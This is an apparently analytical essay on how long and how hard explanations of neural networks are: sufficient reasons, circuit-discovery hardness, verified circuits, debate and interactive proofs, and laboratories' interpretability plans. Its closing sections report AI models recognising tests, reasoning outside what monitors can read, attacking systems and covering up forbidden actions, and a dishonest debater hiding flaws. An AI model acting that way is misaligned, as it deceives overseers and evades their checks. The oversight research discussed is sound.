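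Circuits for 20 tasks are also far from an explanation of a whole model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a step towards one by looking for the meaning of each weight separately. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. If every weight had its own explanation, the full list would grow in proportion to the number of weights. Reading the list for ten million weights at one second per entry would take 116 days, and the reader would still have to work out how the weights act together.

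Kervadec and colleagues found similar patterns of circuit size in the ten models they studied, despite differences in design. If larger models also needed 0.1% of their edges to predict the next token, the length of an explanation would grow in proportion to the number of edges. But the largest of the ten models has only twice as many parameters as the smallest, which is too narrow a range to distinguish proportional growth from much faster growth.

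A direct test would be to train networks of increasing depth on increasingly difficult tasks, then search for the shortest explanation of each, using the same format and requiring the same faithfulness. Small networks would be enough at first. The measured lengths would still be upper limits on the shortest possible, and finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard. If the lengths grew exponentially, short explanations might not exist, or the search might have missed them. If they grew slowly, that would be good evidence that explanations of networks of that kind need not be exponentially long.

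## The cost of finding and checking a short explanation

An explanation only a few words long can still take exponential time to find or check. This is true even of explanations for single decisions, which never have to be long.

### Reasons for one decision

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input features whose values fix the network's output, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a network decides loan applications from five yes-or-no features. It approves applicants who have a steady income and no debts, and also those who have a guarantor and savings. The fifth feature, whether the applicant is already a customer, makes no difference. One applicant has a steady income, no debts and some savings, but no guarantor. "Steady income and no debts" is a sufficient reason for the approval. No single feature is enough, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features.

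A sufficient reason for a single decision needs at most n features, because the complete input always determines the output. Its length therefore can't grow exponentially with n. Parity, for example, needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules as a DNF, but the reason for any one of its answers is the n bits of the input.

It can be hard to tell whether a proposed reason is correct. If it includes 20 of 100 binary features, the other 80 can take 2⁸⁰ combinations of values, or about 10²⁴. One counterexample refutes the reason, but confirming it requires an argument that covers every combination.

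*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are for different kinds of model. Besides sufficient reasons, it covers the smallest change that would reverse a decision. For the applicant above, that change is a single feature, because losing the steady income would lead to a rejection. The paper also covers counting completions, which means fixing some features and counting how many combinations of the others give a yes. If only the steady income is fixed, the network approves 10 of the 16 combinations.

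Their results use some standard classes of problems:

- **P** contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Can changing at most k features reverse the decision?" is in NP, because an input that does so proves the answer.
- **coNP** contains questions where every "no" has such a proof. "Is this a sufficient reason?" is in coNP, because a counterexample proves that it isn't.
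- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains questions such as "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" Here even a correct candidate is not a quick proof, because checking it is a coNP question.
- **#P** contains counting problems, such as counting completions.

A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers believe that complete problems for the last four classes have no polynomial-time algorithms, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

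| Question | Free decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A free decision diagram tests each input at most once on any path, and decision trees are a special case. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Each input contributes a fixed amount to the total, so one can find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and adding them in that order until they guarantee it.

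No such ranking works for networks, because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. ReLU units can also act as logic gates. ReLU(1 − x) computes "not", and ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes "and". Any hard question about logical formulas can therefore be restated as a question about networks of similar size.

The shortest explanation of a decision can be hard to find even for decision trees, which people usually consider readable. The path that an input takes through a tree is already a sufficient reason, so finding one is trivial. But the path may contain unnecessary questions, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete.

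Most of the difficulty is already present in shallow networks. The hardness results of Barceló and colleagues hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues had to use a finer scale of difficulty to find any effect of depth. On that scale, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if a standard type of conjecture holds and the weights don't have too many digits.

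### Why the reasons don't add up

A collection of reasons for single decisions can explain the whole network, but it may have to be exponentially large. A sufficient reason for a "yes" is the same thing as a rule in a DNF, so a collection that covers every "yes" is a complete DNF. For parity, the collection needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ reasons.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that the decision on a single input with n features can have about 2ⁿ/√n minimal sufficient reasons. Each is a set of features that is enough to guarantee the decision, but stops being enough if any feature is left out. For example, if a majority vote has 101 voters and all of them vote "yes", any 51 of those votes are a minimal sufficient reason for the result, which gives about 2 × 10²⁹ reasons. Two auditors could each report a correct reason and have only one vote in common.

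Bassan and colleagues compare these local reasons with a global one, a set of features that is sufficient for every input. For the loan network, this set is income, debts, guarantor and savings. They prove that every function has exactly one minimal global reason if all combinations of features can occur. This reason is always short, but it only lists which features matter. For example, parity and majority on 101 bits have the same global reason, all 101 bits.

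Because there is only one, an algorithm can go through the features in any order and drop each one that never matters. This changes how hard it is to find the smallest reason:

| Model | For one decision | For the whole function |
|---|---|---|
| Free decision diagram | NP-complete | P |
| Linear model | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The global reason is easier to find than the smallest local one for networks and decision diagrams, but harder for linear models. In a linear model with whole-number weights, a feature with weight 1 matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly one less than the threshold. Deciding whether such weights exist is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

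Oddly, it can be easier to rule out gender discrimination in a whole network than in one of its decisions. Confirming that the network's output never depends on gender is coNP-complete. Confirming that gender appears in no minimal reason for a particular decision is harder, about as hard as the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems.

### Realistic inputs

Many combinations of features never occur in practice, so these questions might get easier if they only cover realistic inputs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. Simas took a fixed digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks with four possible values each, and looked for the smallest set of blocks that determines every prediction. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough. On all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, it took 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of images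 that shows why the 11 aren't enough. One pair differs only in the top-left block, which the smaller set leaves out, but the classifier gives the two images different labels.

Leaving out impossible combinations can also mean that there is no longer a unique minimal global reason. If two sensors always agree, for example, either one is enough without the other.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that considering only realistic inputs can make reasons harder to find. Their example is a decision tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels may fail to be a sufficient reason only because the tree's answer would change if the remaining pixels showed part of a cat. Excluding such images requires a second model that recognises realistic ones, and this model may have to be a neural network. Finding a minimal reason takes polynomial time for the tree alone but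 is NP-hard when that network is included, because the explanation then also depends on the network's behaviour.

### Reasons that are nearly always right

Allowing exceptions also makes the problem easier. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, look for a set of features that determines the output with probability at least 1 − ε when the other features are random.

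This can make a reason much shorter. For example, a machine might run when its main switch is on, unless exactly one of its 99 sensors is off. When the switch and all the sensors are on, the only exact sufficient reason includes all 100 features, because changing any one of them would stop the machine. But "the main switch is on" is sufficient with probability above 1 − 10⁻²⁷, because random sensor settings almost never have exactly one sensor off. The short reason is nearly perfect by this measure, but it leaves out that a single sensor failure would stop the machine.

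The smallest reason can still be hard to find when exceptions are allowed. Blanc and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can estimate its size much better than by guessing that it contains every feature. Their own algorithm avoids this obstacle because it has to succeed only for most inputs, and because the size of its reasons is compared with the average over all inputs, not with the smallest possible reason for the given input.

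The algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that approximates the network, without building the whole tree. At each step, it chooses the feature that most stabilizes the output when some features are replaced by random values.

Suppose the output is the parity of two features hidden among many irrelevant ones, and each feature has a 10% chance of being replaced. The output then changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing either relevant feature lowers this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 9.5%, so the algorithm picks a relevant feature. An earlier method instead added whichever feature made the output most predictable. That method can fail here because the output remains equally likely to be 0 or 1 after any single feature is fixed, so it may include all the irrelevant features.

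The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of features and the average size of an exact reason. But the guarantee assumes yes-or-no features and uniformly random inputs, and its exponents are huge. If C is the average size and δ is the fraction of inputs for which the algorithm may fail, combining the steps of the proof gives a limit on the size of a reason proportional to

C⁶ / (ε³⁰ · δ²⁷).

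With ε and δ both at 10%, this is 10⁵⁷ · C⁶, so listing every feature would give a much tighter bound on length. The reasons it finds may well be far shorter than this limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The problem is much easier for monotone functions, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" can never turn an approval into a rejection. The loan network is monotone if we record "no debts" as a "yes". We can check a sufficient reason for an approval by running a monotone model once, with every feature outside the reason set to "no". If the model still approves, it also approves every other setting of those features. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) uses a procedure that finds small reasons for monotone models with few queries.

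### Searching for circuits

Sufficient reasons are black-box explanations. Adolfi and colleagues ask how hard it is to find circuits that explain a network's internal workings. They study multilayer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a separate part. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed.

| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
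|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one neuron that it can't lose? | P | open |

Checking whether a circuit is sufficient for one input takes a single run, so all the difficulty is in finding the circuit. Checking whether it is sufficient for all inputs can itself be hard. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that finding small circuits remains hard when the network has few layers or the circuit is small. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

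They found that one kind of circuit, which they call quasi-minimal, is easy to find. It is sufficient, and it contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Suppose we remove the network's neurons one by one in some fixed order. The full network gives the right output, and we assume the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one neuron must turn a working circuit into a broken one. A binary search can find such a point in about 20 runs for a million neurons. But the resulting circuit may contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that it doesn't need.

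Adolfi and colleagues think this explains much of the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. Common methods remove one component after another as long as the output barely changes, which takes polynomial time. These methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but can't be expected to find the smallest circuits or ones that match the network on all inputs. Yin and colleagues' method is also fast, because it solves a regression problem instead of searching for the smallest faithful circuit. The computation it needs grows only with the square of the number of model locations it covers.

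The evidence from practice fits this explanation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, how localised they are, and whether they are minimal. Circuits built into a model by hand passed, while those found in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit found.

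### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept the heavy computation that checking requires in order to find circuits with proved guarantees. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and give both the same input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance anywhere in a continuous region around the given inputs. Their algorithm goes through the network's parts and removes each one if the verifier can still prove this bound for what remains.

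They compared this with the same algorithm using ordinary tests on sampled inputs. The parts are neurons for MNIST and larger units called convolutional filters for the other three image datasets. "Robust" means the circuit stays within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Dataset | Parts, sampling | Robust, sampling | Time, sampling | Parts, verifier | Robust, verifier | Time, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
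| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 3 min |

In these networks, the guaranteed circuits are more faithful than the others and only 2% to 26% larger, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long.

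The verifier can also check a circuit against different values for the parts of the network outside it. Researchers usually set these parts to zero or to their average, somewhat arbitrarily. Hadad and colleagues let them take any values they could have for inputs in a given region. On MNIST, only 58% of the circuits found with zeros and 56% of those found with averages passed this test. The circuits guaranteed to pass were slightly smaller, with a mean of 17 neurons, compared with 20 for zeros and 19 for averages.

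A circuit can be minimal in several senses, which Hadad and colleagues illustrate with a small network. It has two inputs, x and y, and six parts that compute

y, x, x, x XOR y, x XOR y, and 0.

The output is the parity of all six parts, which always equals y.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one part breaks it | parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | parts 1, 2 and 3 |
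| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | part 1 |

All four circuits compute the right answer for every input, but their sizes range from one to five parts. A researcher who tests only removing one part at a time could stop at three parts and wrongly conclude that the explanation can't be shorter.

The search stops too early here because adding a part can break a working circuit. For example, part 1 works by itself, but parts 1 and 2 together don't. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the regions covered, this can't happen if a circuit has to satisfy both of their guarantees. Removing parts one at a time then always leads to a subset-minimal circuit. So a stricter standard of faithfulness requires more computation for each check but makes the search more reliable.

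They also found a way to prove that no smaller circuit exists. If removing a group of parts breaks the full network, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from that group. After finding many such groups, one can compute the smallest set that includes a part from each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set. In some runs, the circuits found by removing parts one at a time were the same size as this set, so they were the smallest possible.

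The lengths measured for other trained networks were only upper limits. Here there is also a lower limit, but it applies only to circuits made of the network's own parts. Someone who regroups or rewrites those parts might still find a shorter explanation. The networks are also small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle leading models.

### Short texts with hard questions

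Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs, each with a whole-number weight of 30 digits, and answers "yes" if the weights of the selected inputs add up to exactly T. Three ReLU units are enough. If s is the total, the output is

ReLU(s − T + 1) − 2·ReLU(s − T) + ReLU(s − T − 1),

which is 1 when s equals T and 0 for every other whole number. The rule and the list of weights explain this network completely, and they fit on two pages. But finding out whether the network ever answers "yes" means solving a subset-sum problem. A reader could understand every step and still have no idea.

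In the knowledge compilation map, more compact languages generally allow fewer questions to be answered quickly. The same tradeoff applies to explanations of networks. A full table of outputs makes every question simple, since a computer can scan the rows, but the table is exponentially long. Compact descriptions, such as the weights, can make even basic questions hard. For the hard-attention transformers discussed earlier, deciding whether one accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete.

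Translating a network into a different compact format can't remove this difficulty in general. For instance, Preto and Finger's method writes out a network's logical twin in polynomial time. If we could quickly check sufficient reasons on every twin, we could do the same for every network the method covers by writing out its twin first. By the same argument, if such questions are easy in some format, no efficient method can translate every network into that format unless P = NP. Short texts in that format might still exist, but they would be hard to find.

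The trade-off is between languages, so it may not apply to a particular function. Parity has a short ordered decision diagram, and every question in the table about single decisions has a fast answer for it. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for decision diagrams in general, but easy for parity because the answer is always all n bits.

A problem is NP-complete because of its hardest cases, so a typical network may still be easy to analyse. If the weights in the subset-sum network had three digits instead of 30, the possible totals would all be below 100,000. A computer could quickly list every total that a selection of inputs can produce and check whether T is among them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case analysis is a limitation of their work and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

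Programs that solve NP-complete problems often do well on large practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues hope such programs could help find circuits for single inputs. They also think training might produce networks whose structure makes circuits easy to find, but that the evidence so far is against this. That evidence comes mainly from fast methods that returned unfaithful or unnecessarily large circuits. Those failures may be due as much to weaknesses in the methods as to the difficulty of the networks.

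When a network's structure is known, even an exhaustive check can take little computation. Simas could establish which blocks the digit classifier needs without running it on 4.3 billion images, because the classifier is a decision tree. Each of its end points covers a simple set of images, and two end points with different labels conflict if an image from one can match an image from the other on every block that is kept. Comparing the end points in pairs therefore shows whether the kept blocks are enough for all possible images. Simas recommends preserving such structure when building a system, since recovering it afterwards can be much harder.

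## What this means for oversight based on interpretability

Simas wanted to know only which blocks the digit classifier's predictions depend on, and could find out without a complete account of the classifier. Much of oversight is similar, because an overseer, such as a company's safety team, an auditor or a court, usually has a particular question about a model. Whether blow-up is a threat depends on that question.

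### What an overseer needs

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide loan applications. Engineers who want to predict everything the network might do need a full account of it. A regulator who wants to rule out gender discrimination needs a guarantee about one property. A rejected applicant wants the reason for one decision, and the staff who run the network want a signal that flags suspicious cases.

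| Need | Can its length blow up? | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full account | yes in a flat rule list, no in a format like the logical twin | still far too long to read |
| Guarantee about one property | the statement can't, but its written proof probably can | finding a proof |
| Reason for one decision | no | finding a short one and checking it |
| Warning signal | no | knowing what it misses |

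A good choice of format can prevent blow-up in a full account, even if the text is still too long to read. Blow-up is a more serious threat to guarantees, because there a better format probably can't prevent it. "The decision never depends on gender" takes one line to state, but a regulator who doesn't trust the bank also needs a proof. Confirming that a feature never affects the decision is coNP-complete. If every true statement of this kind had a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check quickly, every problem in coNP would also be in NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. If they are right, the shortest proofs for some networks grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size, in any format whose proofs can be checked quickly.

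That claim is about the worst networks, and a trained network may well have a short proof. A weaker guarantee can also be much easier to get. The regulator could take 3,000 random applications, change only the gender in each, and see whether the decision changes. If no decision changes, the regulator can be 95% confident that the same would be true for all but 0.1% of similar applications. This test requires no interpretability, but it would almost certainly miss a rule that applies only to applications with one particular 64-bit code.

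The reason for one decision never has to be longer than the input. Rao makes the stronger claim that explaining a smooth function near a single input takes only about log(L·r/δ) bits, where L limits how steep the function is, r is the radius of the region covered, and δ is the permitted error. The proof works if r is at most δ/L, because the function is then nearly constant and one number can describe it. For larger regions, the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store the function's different values. If the region covered every input, the explanation would be global, and for some functions a global explanation needs exponentially many bits.

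A warning signal only has to correlate with the problem it warns of. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a language model represents partway through its layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in text, some of which contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts the model's internal values into clusters, fits a table to each, and combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. The result is still one table per layer, so its size doesn't depend on how complicated the model's behaviour is.

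A short signal can still be hard to use. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful responses and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million responses, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Someone has to investigate these alarms, which requires explanations of individual decisions.

### Using an explanation nobody could read in full

People could look up single entries in a million-entry explanation, as they do in an encyclopedia, instead of reading all of it. If the explanation had headings and subheadings with ten items under each, a reader who wanted one entry would look at ten items on each of six levels, or 60 in total. Reading the whole text at one entry per second would take about 12 days.

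This works only if the headings are accurate. In the loan network with the secret code, a heading such as "the reference number has no effect" would be correct for nearly every application, and no reader would look underneath it. A computer could calculate a limit on the error that each heading introduces, so that readers know where to look more closely. It would have to be a worst-case limit, because the average error from ignoring the code is tiny. But worst-case limits can become too loose to be useful as errors accumulate from level to level, as they did in the proofs by Gross and colleagues.

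AI systems can also do some of the reading. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the company's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that they use another AI system to work out what the features mean. Reading 30 million labels at one per second would take a person nearly a year. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, which would take about 32 years at that rate. Anthropic has also trained language models to answer questions about their own internal activity in ordinary language, an approach it calls activation oracles.

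But then the overseer has to trust the assistant, which is another network that nobody fully understands. Some answers can be checked without that trust. If the assistant claims to have found two applications that differ only in gender and get different decisions, anyone can run the original network on both. A claim that no such pair exists is much harder to check.

### Checking a large computation through a short conversation

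Interactive proofs, a method from complexity theory, can help check such claims. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that asks unpredictable questions.

For example, suppose a network answers "yes" if x and y are both 1, or if z is 1, which can be written as f = xy + z − xyz. The prover claims that 5 of the 8 possible inputs get a "yes", so the values of f add up to 5. The verifier first asks for the sum over y and z, with x left open. The prover answers 2 + x, and the verifier checks that setting x to 0 and 1 gives 2 + 3 = 5. The verifier then picks a random value for x, say 7, which makes the new total 9. With y left open, the prover answers 1 + 7y, and setting y to 0 and 1 gives 1 + 8 = 9. The verifier picks 4 for y, so the total becomes 29. With z left open, the prover answers 28 − 27z, and setting z to 0 and 1 gives 28 + 1 = 29. Finally, the verifier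 picks 10 for z, which makes the total −242. Putting 7, 4 and 10 into the original formula also gives 28 + 10 − 280 = −242, so the verifier accepts the claim. A prover who started with a wrong total would have had to send a wrong expression in the first round, because the right one doesn't add up to that total. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random value almost always turns a wrong expression into a wrong total for the next round. The total therefore almost always stays wrong until the end, when the verifier catches the error by calculating f directly.

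With 100 inputs, the verifier needs 100 short rounds and one calculation, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ calculations. More complicated formulas produce curves instead of straight lines, but the method still works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites the general theorem that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponential time. This includes every problem in coNP. A short conversation can therefore establish, with overwhelming probability, that a network never uses gender, even if the shortest written proof is astronomically long.

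The prover may still have to do an exponential amount of work. The verifier also learns only that the claim is true, and may understand why no better than before.

The method is also limited when the question involves human judgement. The verifier in the example could evaluate f at 7, 4 and 10 because f is a formula. A lawyer's judgement of whether a contract is fair is not a formula, so the verifier cannot evaluate it at such numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as a black box that answers only ordinary questions, and they point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail for computations that use such a black box.

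Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is doubly efficient debate, in which a second model challenges the first. Suppose a model presents an argument with a million steps, each of which a person could judge. In a simple version, the model states what it has established after half a million steps, and its opponent says whether it agrees. If the opponent agrees, their disagreement must begin in the second half, and otherwise in the first. After about 20 rounds of halving, they reach a single step where they agree on the starting point but not on the result, and a person judges that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the argument is a computation with T steps and S units of memory, the honest model needs time roughly proportional to T·log T and the verifier S·log T. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. In their proposal, people judge debates only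 during training, and afterwards users trust the first model's output unless the second points out a flaw.

The method assumes that the models can write out their reasoning in steps that people could judge correctly, given enough time. A network that relies on concepts no person can grasp would not meet this condition.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, add that debate relies on two models of equal ability, with the right incentives, of which at least one is truthful. The theorem doesn't require equal ability, since an honest model that can carry out the computation itself wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But it does assume that one debater is honest. Whether training produces an honest debater depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may vary between tasks. A dishonest model might also construct an argument with a flaw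 that its opponent can't find in a reasonable time.

Chen and colleagues show that one model is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. Suppose a verdict on a contract depends on 10,000 judgements and would stay the same despite 100 mistakes. If the model got more than 100 judgements wrong, 500 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of missing every mistake. Random checks alone are not enough, because later questions can depend on earlier answers and the model could change the questions. Their protocol makes the model commit to its list of questions and answers at the start by sending checksums, which are short numbers calculated from the whole list.

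A single prover can't handle every computation that involves human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this and explain that if the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. A safety argument can easily be like this, because one overlooked detail can ruin it, as a missed clause can ruin a contract or a missed code an audit of the loan network.

These methods help overseers mainly by making the length of an explanation matter much less once a machine has found it. They help less with finding the explanation. In doubly efficient debate, the honest model must be able to do the whole computation in polynomial time, so the method can't be used for claims that require searching through exponentially many inputs.

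### What laboratories and critics hope for

Amodei states the most ambitious goal, a precise scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. One reason to want such a scan is that a deceptive model would try to behave well, so its behaviour is poor evidence about whether it is deceptive. Another is that nobody can currently put firm limits on a model's mistakes, which keeps AI out of some high-stakes uses. In 2025, Amodei expected that interpretability would reliably diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems by 2027.

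A scan that detects most of a model's problems doesn't have to explain the whole model, so it isn't ruled out even if a full explanation would be exponentially long. Amodei compares it to a medical scan, which helps a doctor find a tumour without describing every cell. As evidence that this can work, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Amodei also hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. That would require a guarantee about every possible prompt, and the proof of that guarantee could be extremely long even if the mechanism is simple.

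*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The author previously believed it was.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that progress had disappointed them and that most existing methods struggle with large models that use tools and reason at length. Translating a model's activity into features leaves a persistent error. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes it hard to measure what the disabled part does. These obstacles are practical, and none implies that a full explanation must be exponentially long.

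They also argue that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with this awareness by comparing the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and the direction they subtracted was a list of numbers.

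Nanda and colleagues now judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. They spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the error in their feature translations and found it unclear what a lower but nonzero error meant. This fits the theory of approximation, where an explanation with a tiny average error can omit the one case that matters. But a task can mislead researchers too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly by catching models that openly admit to lying, but would fail against a more careful liar.

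In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that scientific breakthroughs mostly come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Nanda and colleagues consider full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and don't rule out that it could succeed.

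Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They doubt that a paragraph of about a kilobyte could capture the behaviour of a model with terabytes of weights. If it could, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model instead.

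This is a good argument against an exact one-paragraph explanation, since such a paragraph would be a tiny description of the model's whole function. It has little bearing on longer or less complete explanations. A terabyte model is a billion times the size of a kilobyte paragraph, so an explanation could be much shorter than the model and still much longer than a paragraph. An overseer could use such an explanation with the help of an index and a machine assistant.

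Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that compression loses the rare cases where risks often arise. They prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, and to adjust those patterns directly to make models safer. This avoids the need for a full account of the network, but such a pattern is also a compressed description and can miss rare cases just as easily.

Anthropic's priorities have since moved closer to these views. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand models fully, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that monitoring what models write is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing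 down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out why.

Monitoring requires warning signals, and an investigation requires the reasons behind particular decisions. Neither kind of explanation has to be exponentially long. The change of priorities suggests that Anthropic's researchers don't expect to have a full account soon enough to rely on, but it isn't evidence that one is impossible.

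### Legal duties to explain

If explanations had to be exponentially long, a law that required them might be impossible to obey. Rao similarly argues that a regulator can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once, and calls this a regulatory impossibility theorem.

The proof considers a model whose shortest description exceeds what a person can grasp. The complexity gap theorem implies that any explanation of this model that a person can grasp is wrong on at least one input. Rao adds that the error becomes significant as the model gets more complex, but the bound used to show this is just the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which doesn't depend on the model's complexity. The theorem therefore rules out an explanation with no mistakes, but not one whose mistakes are extremely rare.

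Rao derives three options for regulators: limit the complexity of models, tolerate some error, or stop requiring explanations that people can understand. Rao also recommends separate requirements for each purpose, which would specify the inputs the explanation has to cover, the largest permitted error, the acceptable formats and a maximum length. This is good advice even without the theorem, because an auditor and a rejected applicant need different things.

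It would be hard to tell in advance whether such a requirement is achievable, because Rao measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can calculate in general. A company could show that the standard is achievable for its model by producing an explanation that meets it, but a failure could mean either that no such explanation exists or that the company didn't search well enough.

Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may already contain contradictory demands. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. But it doesn't require a short description that matches the system on every input. For a credit-scoring system, an accurate account of what a score means, how often it is wrong and when not to rely on it could meet much of the requirement.

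Article 86 of the same law gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. It applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Exceptions include systems that manage critical infrastructure. Under the law as adopted in 2024, this right starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, so the timetable may have changed.

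Blow-up does not make this duty impossible. For the applicant in the earlier example, "steady income and no debts" is a complete and exact reason for the approval. Finding the shortest reason may be infeasible for a larger network, but Article 86 doesn't require the shortest one.

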